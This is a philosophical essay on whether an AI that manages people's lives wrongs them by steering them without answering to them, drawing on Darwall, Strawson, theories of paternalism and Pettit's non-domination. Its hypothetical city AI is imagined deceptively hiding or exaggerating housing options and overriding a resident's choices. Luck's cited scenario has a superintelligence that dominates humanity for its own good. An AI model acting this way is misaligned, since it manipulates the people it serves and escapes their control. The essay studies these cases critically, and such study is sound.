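# Human standing to make demands of AI: being managed rather than addressed

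## What it means to have standing to make demands

In moral philosophy, standing is the authority to make a claim on someone and to hold them accountable for meeting it. A lender has standing over a borrower, and a patient has it over a surgeon who promised to operate on her. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that everyone also has a basic form of standing simply as a person, and that this authority is part of what people mean by human dignity. He calls it second-personal because people exercise it by addressing a "you", as in "You owe me this" or "You had no right to do that." His book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) is the main statement of the theory.

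The theory bears on artificial intelligence because an AI system could come to run much of a person's life by predicting how she will respond and using those predictions to steer her. This could benefit her greatly even if the system never treated anything she said as a demand on it. Whether that would wrong her depends on what standing is and what respecting it requires.

### The foot

Darwall's usual example is someone standing on your foot. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) compares two ways of giving that person a reason to move.

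You can get him to see that you are in pain and to feel for you. If this works, he wants the pain to stop and sees it as a bad state of affairs that there is some reason to change. On Darwall's account, that reason already existed, and sympathy only lets the other person see it. Anyone who could relieve you has the same reason, though he happens to be well placed to act on it. Philosophers call a reason like this agent-neutral. You might convey it without speaking to him, through a grimace or a whimper aimed at nobody.

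Or you can demand that he move. Your reason now concerns his relation to you, because he is hurting another person and people can reasonably demand that others not do that. To accept this reason, he has to accept that you have the authority to make the demand, and therefore that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. A man who moves out of sympathy has accepted neither. Darwall uses the term "second-personal reason" for a reason that exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act.

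Such reasons are agent-relative, which means that you cannot state them without mentioning the person whose reasons they are. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, shows the difference this makes. Your interference with one person's choices could shock an onlooker into giving up his plan to interfere with someone else's in the same way. One interference will occur whether or not you interfere, so the badness of interference gives you no reason on balance to hold back. But your victim has a claim against you, which gives you a reason not to interfere with her yourself, whatever the onlooker then does.

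The owner of the foot can tell the man to get off it as one member of the moral community to another, as any bystander could. She can also demand it as the person he is hurting, which lets her forgive him or let the matter drop, as a bystander cannot. In an interview with Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, Darwall illustrated the difference with the two cases against O. J. Simpson. The people of California prosecuted Simpson for murder, while the estate of Nicole Brown Simpson and the parents of Ronald Goldman brought the civil suit.

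A directed duty is one that someone owes to a particular person, whom they wrong by breaking it. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard disputes Darwall's claim about the foundation of morality, but she credits him with making sense of directed duties. A curator has duties regarding the paintings in her care, but she doesn't owe those duties to the paintings. Korsgaard writes in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007) that second-personal reasons help explain what is different when a duty is owed to someone.

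A person can have standing to make demands without having a grievance. Darwall used his interview with Marshall as an example. Because Darwall had agreed to take part, Marshall's asking a question gave him some reason to answer it. Darwall added that Marshall could expect an answer, which is more than predicting one. Someone who only predicts an answer has no grounds for complaint if none comes.

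### Four notions that come together

Darwall defines four notions in terms of one another. Call the person who makes a demand A and the person who receives it B.

- A has practical authority over B if, and only if, B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying.
- B is responsible to A if, and only if, A has the authority to make some valid demand of B, which thereby gives B a second-personal reason to comply.
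- A valid claim or demand is one that lies within A's practical authority over B, so that B has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to A for doing so.
- A second-personal reason consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with practical authority over the agent, and the agent is accountable for complying with it.

Darwall's definitions are deliberately circular. "Creditor", "debtor" and "debt" are also defined in terms of one another, so a child who has learned one of the words has more or less learned all of them.

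Darwall concludes from this circle that premises containing none of its notions can't entail a conclusion that contains them. This matters for any system defended by its results. In the foot example, suppose your pain is bad, the man could end it without losing anything, and the world would be better if he did. These facts give him a reason to move his foot, but they don't entail that you may demand it or that he answers to you if he refuses. Adding further benefits doesn't change this, because each is another fact about how good some state of the world would be.

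Even if treating you as having authority over your own foot would have the best results, it doesn't follow that you have that authority. The good results are a reason to want people to treat you that way, and perhaps to train them to. Similarly, believing that a tumour is benign may be comforting, but the comfort doesn't show that it is benign.

If a group of notions can only be explained through one another, it is not surprising that nothing outside the group entails them, so this point alone may not prove much. Darwall's argument depends more on his further claim that rights, moral obligation and respect for persons belong to the group. He supports this claim with John Stuart Mill's remark that we call an act wrong only if we think the person deserves punishment for it, if only by his own conscience. He also contrasts morality with logic. Logic requires you not to contradict what follows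 from things you know, but nobody has standing to demand this of you unless, say, the two of you are trying to work something out together. So a requirement can exist even if no one has standing to demand that you meet it. Darwall holds that a man who strictly followed a rule against stepping on feet, but denied that he answered to anyone for it, would not be respecting anyone's right.

The argument also does not rule out scepticism or utilitarianism. A sceptic can accept all four definitions and deny that anyone really has the authority they describe. A utilitarian can still defend his theory if he starts from the premise that people have equal authority to make claims, and argues that they can claim equal attention to their preferences. Darwall sketched this defence in an interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), published as *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, but did not say that he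 found it convincing. It avoids his objection because it starts from a premise about claims.

### Dignity, respect and competence

In this theory, dignity is a standing, which Darwall identifies with the authority to demand that others comply with the norms through which people respect one another as free and equal. Kant is a source of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) quotes him as writing that a person has a dignity "by which he exacts respect for himself", and to exact respect is to demand it from somebody.

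The respect in question is recognition respect, which means giving a person's authority its due weight when deciding how to act. In 1977, Darwall distinguished it from appraisal respect, which is thinking well of someone's character or conduct. A judge can have a very low opinion of a defendant and still give him the full hearing he is due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists accept the distinction, though some object that it leaves out the awe that Kant thought the moral law inspires.

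Darwall later criticized his own 1977 account of respect. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) recounts the objection from his 2006 book that the earlier account allowed one to respect a person just by recognizing that she is a person, without standing in any relation to her. On his later view, to respect someone as a person one has to acknowledge her authority, and acknowledge it to her.

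The last term, second-personal competence, is the ability to recognise a valid demand, act on it for that reason and hold oneself responsible. Advice doesn't presuppose this ability. You can tell a man to trust you and take his medicine for his own good without supposing that he could ever see the point himself. But if you demand that he get off your foot and mean to hold him to it, you suppose that he can see why he should, at least once you have pointed it out. Otherwise it would make no sense to blame him for not moving.

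Darwall bases people's dignity, and their basic authority to make demands, on their ability to enter into relations in which each is accountable to the other. Critics object that this account serves infants and animals badly, and he replies that trustees may hold and press claims for them.

### The sergeant and the private

Darwall uses a case from the army, where authority runs one way by design, to answer the objection that all this fits only dealings between equals and that much authority is one-sided.

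When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, he has a reason to obey because she has the rank to order it. If she belonged to the Red Army and he to the White, her words would give him no such reason. She isn't informing him of something, as she would be if she told him who commanded the Third Army. Nor is she relying on the pleasure she would get from watching him, although she loves watching soldiers train in an example from the review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So far, only the sergeant has standing to give the other orders.

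But an order does more than point to a reason. The sergeant who gives it holds the private responsible for obeying, and would think it right to blame him if he refused without an excuse. Darwall understands blame as roughly the message that you are to blame and should be able to see this for yourself. The sergeant must therefore suppose that the private can look at his own conduct from a point of view they share, accept her authority from there, and hold himself to the order. So both of them already have the authority to hold him to account.

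A sergeant sees signs that a private is about to disobey her order, and she reminds him that disobedience means detention. If she has the rank to give the order, she is warning him of a penalty that goes with an obligation. If someone without the rank made the same threat, it would be coercion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this distinction by saying that the gunman obliges his victim, while the law purports to obligate the citizen. The sergeant has to believe in some such difference to regard her own order as more than a threat, and this means believing that the private has a standing that a bare threat would violate, whoever made it. As Korsgaard puts it, the sergeant commands him as a person who happens to be a soldier under her command. This limits what she can order, because he must be able to accept the order consistently with his own dignity.

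The argument's modest claim is that anyone who blames a person for disobeying an order assumes he could have recognised it as binding. This is hard to deny. The ambitious claim is that everyone who makes demands is thereby committed to an equal authority shared by all. This requires a further step, from the private's authority over himself to his authority to make claims on others. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the official argument for the ambitious claim "very difficult".

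Another limit, which matters more for machines, is that the argument applies only to people who make demands. A sergeant might get the push-ups she wants by rearranging the barracks so that the private falls into doing them without an order. She would then address nothing to him and so presuppose nothing about him, which means she could not be accused of contradicting herself. If she wrongs him, it must be on some ground other than her own presuppositions.

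### Strawson's two attitudes

The rearranging sergeant takes what Strawson (1962) called the "objective attitude" toward the private, a term older than Darwall's theory. *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture to the British Academy, set out to show what is at stake in disputes about free will by describing how people ordinarily react to one another. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it in contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I won't resent the accident. People care a great deal about the goodwill or ill will behind what others do to them, and resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are reactions to it.

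There are two ways to talk someone out of resenting another person. We can say "He didn't mean to" or "He was pushed", which denies only that he showed ill will this time and still treats him as a responsible person. Or we can say "He's only a child", or that his mind is deranged, which invites the listener to see the person himself differently and to stop resenting him altogether.

Strawson calls our ordinary stance toward other people the participant attitude. We see the other person as a party to a relationship, someone to resent, thank, blame and argue with. He contrasts this with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, or the love that two adults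 feel for each other. Strawson writes that if my attitude to you is wholly objective, I may fight you but cannot quarrel with you, and I may talk to you and even negotiate with you but cannot reason with you. At most I can pretend to quarrel or reason with you.

He doesn't say why negotiation remains possible and reasoning does not. A plausible explanation is that a negotiator can treat everything you say as evidence of what you will settle for and choose an offer accordingly, but someone reasoning with you has to allow that what you say might show them to be mistaken.

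The two attitudes are not entirely exclusive. A nurse can manage a patient's panic and, a minute later, argue with him in earnest about his treatment. People also take the objective attitude toward normal adults, to escape the strains of involvement, to help them make policy, or out of curiosity. Strawson thought that human nature normally keeps us from doing this for long, but there is no obvious reason why a machine built to predict and steer people should share that limit.

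Darwall adopts Strawson's idea that to resent someone is implicitly to make a demand of them. Strawson's lecture is mostly about when we stop making such demands of others. Standing is equally at issue when someone resents what we have done and we treat their resentment as a symptom rather than a demand.

### Ana and the city's AI

These distinctions are easier to keep apart in an invented case, in which a single AI runs a city's health care, housing and work. It serves Ana, a resident, well. Her asthma is under control, her flat is dry, and she likes her job. The system then moves her to a flat across the river from her sister because it correctly predicts that she will be healthier there. Ana complains. Three versions of the system each handle her complaint differently.

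In version 1, the system already gets what it needs to look after her from medical records and sensors, and nothing she says about the move makes any difference.

Version 2 treats the complaint as data about her satisfaction. It lowers its estimate of how content she is and looks for the best way to make her content again. It may move her back, but it may just as well find her a choir on the new side of the river, or send a kind message when it is most likely to soothe her. It would have done the same if a sensor had detected her unhappiness from her pulse. Like the grimace in the foot example, her complaint serves only as evidence of how she feels, and it would be equally good evidence if she had addressed it to nobody.

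Version 2 is a difficult case for a theory of respect because it pays close attention to Ana, and a designer could have it give great weight to the fact that she is a person who cares where she lives. That might count as recognition respect under Darwall's 1977 definition, but it doesn't under his later account, because nothing in it acknowledges that Ana has any authority. Darwall remarks that we don't respect the law in the way a fighter respects his opponent's left jab. Version 2 aims only to benefit Ana, but it treats her complaints much as the fighter treats the jab, as events whose consequences it has to plan for.

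Version 3 treats Ana's complaint as a claim that it must meet or justify refusing. It answers to her, which involves treating her demand as a limit on what it may do, telling her its actual reasons for acting, and making amends if it was at fault. All three versions might leave Ana in the same flat, equally healthy and content by spring, in which case comparing outcomes would not distinguish them.

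Version 3 can turn Ana down. Accountability, as Darwall describes it, may require considering a claim even when it doesn't require complying with it, and perhaps a family with a sick child needs the old flat more than she does. In that case version 3 has to tell her so, and she can dispute it. If Ana stops minding before she gets a reply, version 3 still owes her one, whereas version 2 has nothing left to do.

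## The case that perfect service without answering is still a wrong

Darwall describes a man who never steps on anyone's feet but denies that anyone may demand this of him. The man behaves better than most people. Darwall allows that the man may treat the rule against stepping on feet as the weightiest possible reason, one that cancels every reason against it. Even so, the man doesn't respect the people whose feet he avoids.

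A man who follows a rule against stepping on people's feet, but thinks nobody has authority over that rule, usually behaves just like a man who respects them. The difference would show if he stepped on a woman's foot by accident. He might resolve to walk more carefully, but he would see no reason to apologize to her in particular. It would also show if she told him to go ahead and step on her foot to get past her on a crowded train. If she had a right, she could waive it, but in his view her permission doesn't lift the rule.

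Version 2 of Ana's AI, which treats her complaint about the move as data about her satisfaction, has the same defect. Its designers could add a strict rule against moving any resident who has said no. Ana would then be protected in the way that people's feet are protected from Darwall's man. If the system broke the rule by mistake, it would correct the error and adjust its procedures, but it would not recognize that it owed her anything more.

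### The argument in steps

In its strongest form, the argument that version 2 wrongs Ana runs as follows.

1. Where Ana lives is hers to decide, within the limits that other people's claims set. Someone who knows better what is good for her does not thereby get to decide it.
2. To have a claim over a matter like this is, in part, to have the authority to demand that others honour it and to hold them accountable if they don't.
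3. Anyone who takes charge of such a matter respects that authority only by answering to her.
4. An AI that takes charge of it owes her the same respect that a human official would.
5. Version 2 has taken charge of where she lives and does not answer to her.
6. To deny someone the respect one owes her is to wrong her, even if it leaves her no worse off.

Therefore version 2 wrongs Ana, however well it serves her.

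Premise 5 only describes the case, but people dispute all the others. On Joseph Raz's service conception, authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Someone who holds this view can reject premise 1, because good enough service could give the system the right to decide. Some philosophers think that people have claims whether or not they can press them, so they reject premise 2. On their view, a system would honour Ana's claims by giving her everything she had a claim to, even if it never listened to her.

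Critics of domination, which is subjection to a power one doesn't control, reject premise 3. They think Ana needs control over the system, and that an answer is unnecessary if she has control and not enough if she lacks it. Anyone who thinks an AI can neither respect nor disrespect people rejects premise 4, and anyone who thinks Ana has lost nothing rejects premise 6.

### The middle-aged daughter and her broccoli

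Darwall supports the first premise with a case about parents. When a small child protests eating something healthy, her parents may give the protest little or no weight of its own, though they should still consider what they can learn from it about her welfare, such as how unpleasant the meal will be for her. But if she comes back to live with them in middle age, it would be disrespectful even to urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli, because what she eats is up to her.

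Version 2 does with Ana's complaint what these parents may do with a small child's.

The parents might know that running her own life is part of what makes their daughter's life go well, give this a lot of weight, and still conclude that she will be better off if they nag her into eating the broccoli. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but he objects that even if they were right, they would have failed to recognize her authority to demand that they let her choose. He calls paternalism of this sort "primarily a failure of respect".

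Darwall distinguishes between valuing autonomy as a benefit and valuing it as a demand. As a benefit, autonomy is one of the things that make a life good. A follower of Bentham values it only as a means to pleasure, while Mill, on Darwall's reading, makes it part of happiness itself. On either view, someone who cares about Ana will want her to have autonomy, but may weigh it against her lung health. As a demand, autonomy is a claim she has on other people, and it settles who decides. A designer could build version 2 around autonomy as a benefit. The system would offer Ana plenty of choices because people thrive on them, and would withdraw a choice whenever it predicted that she would thrive more without it.

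Aiming to satisfy Ana's preferences would not by itself avoid the problem, because a system can give them great weight in its calculations and still not answer to her for the result. Darwall points out that preferences and welfare often diverge, as when environmentalists work for results they won't live to see. He conjectures that moral and political theorists moved from counting pleasure to counting preferences because they felt people have a claim to a kind of vote in what concerns them. If so, it would be more direct to recognize that claim.

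Designers of AI face the same question. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, asks when a system may put a user's longer-term good ahead of what she says she wants. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and suggests individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. On Darwall's view, even a perfect definition would not settle who may decide where Ana lives.

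The broccoli comparison has a limit, because what the daughter eats is almost entirely her own business, while city flats are scarce and who gets one affects other people. It still holds for Ana because the system moved her for the sake of her own health. If it had moved her to make room for a sick child, the move would not have been paternalistic, and her complaint would have to be that the system gave her no answer.

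### Substituted judgment

Darwall agrees with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin about what is most troubling in paternalism. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes Shiffrin's 2000 definition. In short, A acts paternalistically toward B when A substitutes her own judgment or agency for B's because she thinks hers is in some respect better, and the matter concerns B's interests or is legitimately under B's control.

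This definition doesn't mention force. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) illustrates the definition with two brothers. Angus has decided to quit smoking, but Malcolm expects him to fail, so every morning Malcolm buys every carton of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops. He violates none of Angus's rights and even helps him quit. But he treats Angus like a child, because he works around him when he could have talked to him. An AI that ran a city's housing and work could arrange far more of a person's surroundings than Malcolm can.

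Groll points out that when we say A has substituted her judgment for B's, we imply that the judgment was B's to make. If B gets his way in the end, nobody says that he substituted his judgment for A's. The word doesn't carry this implication in hockey, where Mats Naslund could substitute for Bob Gainey in a Montreal Canadiens game without taking anything that was properly Gainey's. So Shiffrin's definition takes the first premise of the argument for granted, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the decision was Ana's.

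An example from LSE's *Identity Threat* offers some independent support. Tina steers Ursula's choice of where to study. Ursula may well admit that Tina knows more about education, but she is unlikely to admit that Tina is entitled to guide her choices. Ana could likewise grant that the system predicts her asthma better than she does without granting that it is entitled to guide her choices.

Groll holds that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely for their own good, unless they authorize someone else. He thinks friends and partners authorize each other implicitly. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, objects that this view would condemn some ordinary presents. Amy owes her colleague Sam no apology for buying him a book for his birthday. But if Sam has asked not to be given a book and Amy gives him one anyway, hoping he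 will come to enjoy reading, Sheintul thinks Amy wrongs him by ignoring his request about something that is his to decide. Sheintul leaves open whether there is a distinct right against this. Her account fits Ana's case better than Groll's does, because few people would object to a system that dried out Ana's walls without being asked, but it is hard to defend one that overrode her choice of where to live.

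*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) builds on Shiffrin's idea by separating three powers people use in making choices: recognizing options as worth considering, weighing them against each other, and carrying out the choice. In Cholbi's example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult son not to drink. She could censor his surroundings so thoroughly that drinking never occurs to him as an option. She could let him consider it but exaggerate the dangers. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide from him that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him out.

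All three methods involve deceit, but Cholbi ranks the censorship as the worst and the hidden phone call as the mildest. The hidden call serves a goal her son has chosen, while the exaggeration distorts how he chooses his goals and the censorship limits which goals he can choose. An AI could leave the flats near Ana's sister off the list it shows her, or overstate how damp they are. If she had already decided to move for her health, it could hold back a message that might make her waver. Cholbi expects paternalists to use whichever method works most easily, although a conscientious one would choose the least invasive. A system that chose a method only by its predicted effects would have no reason to prefer the mildest.

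Even if Ana's judgment really is worse, Cholbi argues that respecting someone's power of choice means respecting it when she uses it badly, provided that she is at least minimally competent. We have to set aside some of what we know about her weaknesses, much as a judge sets aside hearsay. This is a demanding standard for a system whose usefulness comes from modelling people accurately. The philosopher David Enoch argues, in an objection that Fox reports, that nobody has a moral right to be thought well of, so the system could keep its low estimate of how well Ana judges risks to her health. But it could not treat that estimate as settling who decides.

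Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, thinks governments have more latitude. He argues that a state doesn't deny anyone's moral status by acting on a justified low view of people's capacities, and he counts it in the state's favour that general laws don't distinguish finely between individuals. The second point would help to defend a rule that closed all damp flats, but it is less help in defending a system that moved Ana based on a detailed model of her.

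Shiffrin and Cholbi both describe paternalism partly by what the paternalist thinks of the other person, and it is unclear whether an AI thinks anything of anyone. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), avoids this difficulty by locating the wrong in what an act expresses, namely that the actor knows better. In one of his examples, which Fox discusses, a park ranger's sign forbids climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens, and climbers reasonably take it to mean that the authorities know best. On Cornell's account, the climbers have been insulted even though nobody intended it, and a machine could presumably insult people in the same way. Fox objects that this counts far too much as paternalism. He thinks the insult is simply a lack of recognition respect, which burglary victims can also suffer.

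### Nowheresville

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) imagined Nowheresville, a world with as much benevolence, sympathy and pity as possible, but where nobody can claim anything. He then added duties, but only in the sense of things people must do. Drivers there stop at red lights because the law requires it. They owe one another nothing, so after a collision nobody has a grievance, whoever was at fault. Good work often earns a reward, but the reward is like a tip in the original sense: servants are grateful to get one but have no complaint if they don't.

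These people lack the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones or his representative can claim the money. Jones can also release Smith from the debt. Feinberg believed that claiming enables people to look others in the eye as equals, and he suggested that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". He thought that someone with a plausible case is entitled to a fair hearing, even if the other side turns out to have stronger reasons and the claim fails.

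People in Nowheresville can still criticize each other, and course notes from Pomona College raise the question of why that isn't enough for self-respect. If a neighbour leaves trash in your yard, criticizing him and making a claim against him are both ways of putting social pressure on him, and neither will remove the trash. According to further notes from Pomona College, criticism doesn't give the victim a complaint of her own, because everyone in Nowheresville is equally well placed to object to a breach of duty. Ana could tell version 2 that it had made a mistake, but so could the man next door, and the system would weigh the two reports by how informative they were.

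Feinberg also describes a variant in which people make promises, sign contracts and marry, but owe all the resulting obligations to God or a sovereign. One of his models is Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where the ruler has a duty to treat his subjects well but owes it only to God. So King David, after having Uriah killed, could tell God "To Thee only have I sinned." Small children go through a similar stage. A boy who has kicked his brother may gladly apologize to his father but bitterly resent apologizing to his brother, because that would admit that he can wrong his brother.

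An AI with duties only to its developer would treat its users as this boy treats his brother. Suppose the company that built Ana's system has instructed it to be kind and honest with residents and to consider their wishes. If it fails to do this with Ana, it breaches a duty to the company. Engineers retrain it, perhaps using her report, and it treats her better the next month. But she has only supplied information about a breach of duty to the company. Better instructions would improve how the system treats her, but it would still owe its duties only to the company.

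Feinberg considers whether a promise made to one person can give someone else a right. When John buys life insurance and names Mary as the beneficiary, she has a right to the money after his death, although the company promised her nothing. A marriage vow made to God might give the spouse a right in the same way. Feinberg finds this needlessly complicated for marriage, which involves only two people, but it suits AI better because the developer, the AI and the user are three parties. A developer could give users claims under its instructions, let them press or waive those claims themselves, and undertake to answer them. Ana would then no longer be in Nowheresville, at least in her dealings with the company.

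Nowheresville is imperfect evidence for the argument about Ana, though, because that argument has to hold even when service never lapses. In Nowheresville, masters and judges have occasional lapses, and some people go without things they need. Much of what makes the place repellent may be that these people can't protest.

### If Ana gets the same treatment either way

If Ana would be equally well off under version 3, which answers her complaint, what has version 2 taken from her? If it has taken nothing, it is hard to see how it wronged her.

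One reply is that she did not get the same treatment, because only version 3 gave her reasons that she could dispute. A similar case is a cleaner whose employer owes her £500 a week. He denies that he owes her anything, but gives her £500 every Friday out of generosity. She has as much money as she would if he were paying her wages, but she could reasonably object that he treats what he owes her as a present.

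Perhaps we are troubled only because he might stop, since people who think they are giving presents are less reliable than people who think they are paying debts. The following case removes that concern, because nothing in it depends on what happens later. Officials leave one woman off the register for a referendum that will never be repeated. They predict how she would vote and add that vote to the count. The prediction is correct, so the totals are exactly what they would have been. Most people would say that the officials have wronged her, although they gave her preference the same weight as everyone else's.

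Someone who thinks that only welfare matters can explain this reaction away. Officials who cast other people's votes for them are dangerous in real life, and we may be applying a sensible suspicion to an artificial case where it doesn't belong. The defender of the argument can't reply by finding some further benefit the woman didn't get, because a designer could have version 2 supply that benefit to Ana and the system would still not answer to her. If Darwall is right that facts about benefits never entail that anyone has authority, a designer can't defend version 2 by its results alone. But then his own side also has no argument to offer people who accept only premises about benefits. It has to rely on the judgment about cases like the referendum, which seems to me hard to give up.

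The wrong might still be small. Cholbi and Groll hold that paternalism counts against an act without always making it impermissible, and Cholbi allows that a large enough benefit can justify it. Fox adds that genuine care for a person makes the insult less severe, because it shows that she matters for her own sake. If Ana's old flat had been likely to kill her, and there had been no time to consult her, a defender of the argument could agree that the system should have moved her. But when version 3 would have done her just as much good, the benefit can't justify version 2's failure to answer her, because she could have had both the benefit and an answer.

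## The view that the wrong is unchecked power

Suppose the AI that runs Ana's city answers all her complaints. It tells her its real reasons and makes amends when it is at fault, but nobody in the city could stop it if it chose to behave differently. A philosopher in the republican tradition would say that Ana still has a serious complaint, one that no answer from the AI can resolve. Republicans object to domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one doesn't control, whether or not anyone uses it. The word goes back to Rome, where *dominatio* was a master's relation to his slave. A slave with an easy-going master might do as he liked all day, but only because the master let him.

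### Pettit's three conditions

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern version of this idea. Under his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, you interfere with a choice if you remove one of the options, replace it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. Manipulating how someone sees an option is a way of misrepresenting it, so Ana's AI would interfere with her choice if it exaggerated how damp the flats near her sister were. But domination requires only the capacity to interfere. An employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics dominates her even while letting her say what she likes at election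 time.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to describe power that lacks a check, not to criticize the motives of whoever holds it. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judge those interests. He argued that the check comes from people's ability to contest a decision more or less effectively. A complaints desk that records objections but never changes anything would not be enough.

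People can also interfere without dominating. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) quotes Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up his drinks cupboard. If he asked you to lock it and can get the key back with a day's notice, you interfere with him every evening, but he remains in charge.

The "certain choices" in the definition are mainly what Pettit calls basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. His modern examples include moving house, so the decision about Ana's flat is a central case.

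Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye and neither has good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. Feinberg used the same image, but he thought that making claims lets people do this. Pettit's test concerns whether people have good reason for fear, whether or not they feel it. A timid man may fear a harmless neighbour, and someone may discover only years later that another person had power over her. This matters with an AI that is good at putting people at ease. Version 2 of Ana's system might soothe her so well that she never feared it, but she and the system would still fail the test.

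### Sparrow on friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He supposes that engineers have solved the "Friendly AI problem" of making sure that a superintelligent system cares about human welfare. People would still be its pets, and even a kind owner's pet is free to run and play only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, concern for human freedom gives us strong reason to halt it.

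Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power exercised for our good is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. On this view, it would not be enough for a defender of friendly AI to reply that it would interfere only when this was in our interests. This objection goes beyond the complaint that paternalism is disrespectful, because it would apply even to a system that had never overridden anyone, as long as it could.

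Sparrow sees some merit in the idea that an AI system could ask people what they want and then do it, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason", which involves two requirements. A government must listen to reasons and justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could listen as carefully as anyone could wish, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, it could not meet the second requirement.

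Engineers might instead build the system so that it never wants to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that if such a machine wanted to "eat" us, it could, so we would still depend on what it wanted. To preserve our freedom, its design would have to make it unable to act against us. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with the limit would be a genuine agent. If the system's motives could never change, any mistake in its idea of our interests would also be permanent.

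The third reply is the hardest for Sparrow to answer. On Pettit's 1997 wording, power is not arbitrary if something forces it to track people's interests as they judge them, and a design that left the system no other motive might seem to meet that condition. Pettit's later wording gives the reply less support, because the test becomes whether the person interfered with controls the interference. Ana doesn't control an AI just because its engineers gave it good motives.

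Pettit's 2026 paper also distinguishes between an agent that could choose to interfere with you now and the possibility that some agent will one day gain that power. Everyone lives with the possibility of a future tyrant, but an AI that already assigns Ana's flat and her job has power over her today, however reliable its intentions are. An AI that could only advise the housing office, and could not bypass it, would not have that power.

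### Luck on wanting God to exist

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also show that we should not want God to exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which Swinburne argues makes God perfectly good. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons, might consult us first, and could not want anything immoral, but we couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Each of Sparrow's answers therefore works as well against God as against a friendly AI. Anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free.

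Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that make people extremely decadent, despite the system's efforts to prevent this. To protect their luxury, people plan to attack any alien civilization that has superintelligent AI or is close to it. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity ends up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though humanity has a master.

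He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Such a dominator would not step in every time somebody did something wrong, because interfering reduces freedom. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly.

Luck finds an everyday precedent in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's (2021) work on parents' domination of their children. Gheaus thinks society should not remove every possibility of parents using their power arbitrarily and with impunity, because doing so would sacrifice children's interest in adequate care, including the intimacy they share with their parents. She asks instead for the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" compatible with that interest.

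The comparison with God works as a reply to people who want God to exist, but someone who would rather there were no God can accept it and keep Sparrow's conclusion. It also leaves out two differences. First, God is good by definition, while an AI is only as good as its engineers manage to make it, and everyone else has to trust that they succeeded. Second, nobody decides whether God exists, but if a company builds a superintelligence, particular people have put everyone else in its power, and everyone else can complain to them.

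Luck's story about the aliens supports less than it may seem to. The AI in it protects third parties. Pettit counts something as a basic liberty only if everyone can enjoy it together, so nobody has a basic liberty to destroy other civilizations, and a republican state may forbid that as it forbids murder. The story is unusual because the only people who could check the AI are the ones planning the atrocity. It suggests that domination can be worth accepting to prevent something terrible, but this does little to justify a system moving Ana across the river for her asthma. Luck himself agrees that the people in the second future have lost some freedom.

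The parallel with parents is weaker. Luck points out that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he explicitly declines to argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. Courts and teachers also watch parents, who lose most of their power when the child grows up. In Darwall's example of a middle-aged daughter who refuses to eat her broccoli, the parents lost that power decades ago. A superintelligence would have no higher authority overseeing it, and people would never outgrow its power over them.

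In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, a short reply to Luck, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. Luck's proposal depends on having the right kind of dominator, so people would need some way to find out whether an AI would be one. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that it would.

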